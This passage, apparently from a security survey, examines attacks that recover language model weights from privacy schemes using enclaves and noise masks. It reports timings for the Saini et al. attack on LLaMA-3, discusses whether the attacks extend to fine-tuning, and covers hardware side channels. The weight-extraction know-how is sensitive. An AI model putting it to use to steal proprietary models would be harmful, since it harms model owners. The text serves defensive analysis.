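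In simulations, finding the secret order for one layer took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B, 25 minutes for LLaMA-3 70B and 101 minutes for LLaMA-3.1 405B. At that rate, all 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the same as the original.

The scheme converts all weights and activations to integers because the one-time pad, which was meant to improve security, needs whole numbers. This conversion removes the rounding errors that limit attacks on ordinary transformer blocks, so the recovery is exact.

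The obvious repairs don't stop the attack. If the enclave uses a random selection of its stored vectors each time, the attacker needs more messages but still succeeds. If it stores more vectors, the attack time grows only in proportion to their number, and a 128-megabyte enclave has room for at most about 56 per layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Generating fresh noise each time is safe, but it was 37 to 55 times slower. Saini and colleagues call for new protocols that are fast without reusing secrets, but don't offer one. Similarly, TEESlice's one-time pad protects the private slices only if the enclave never reuses it.

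### Do the inference results carry over to fine-tuning?

The attacks on partial shielding, lightweight masks, ArrowCloak and precomputed noise all targeted inference. The weaknesses should mostly carry over to fine-tuning when the base model stays frozen and the client trains only an adapter, because the disguised base weights are then the same as during inference and the same algebra exposes them.

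Fine-tuning could give the attacker more information. Backpropagation multiplies the gradients by the same weights as the forward pass, so if an outside processor does this work, its owner sees a second set of disguised messages about those weights. A disguise that protects the forward messages may not protect the backward ones. Fine-tuning also produces far more messages than the 14,346 queries Saini and colleagues needed for a layer of LLaMA-3 8B, although they chose their queries specially.

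Training that changes the base weights may be harder to attack, since copies from different times no longer contain the same matrix. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) considers this for a model that several parties train together, each running one stage. The scheme keeps changing the disguise on the weights. An attacker who saw the same activations enter a stage at two different times could solve for the matrix that links the two disguises. According to the paper, an attacker can force this repetition. If the weights have changed in between, the equations no longer hold exactly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that an approximate solution might still be good enough, but none of these studies tested that.

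### Keeping the whole computation in protected hardware

If all the weights stay inside protected hardware, the attacker has no exposed layers to copy and no disguised matrices to compare. Newer hardware makes this more practical. Enclaves on phones may have only 16 to 64 megabytes of memory, but recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect many gigabytes, and some of NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors also have protected modes. Many ordinary devices still have nothing comparable, so designers keep returning to partial protection.

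This approach relies on secure hardware instead of a mathematical assumption, and the studies above all treat the enclave as perfectly sealed. Zhou and colleagues list other work that recovers weights by disturbing or observing the hardware, including *HyperTheft* (2024), which steals the weights of enclave-protected networks by studying patterns in their encrypted data. Belikov and Fedotov warn that some protected graphics processors leave their main memory unencrypted. A provider who relies on protected hardware has to trust its manufacturer and keep up with newly discovered leaks.

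Even if the enclave's hardware is perfectly secure, a client can still use the attacks from earlier sections on whatever the enclave releases, whether answers, gradients, inner activations or several merged checkpoints.
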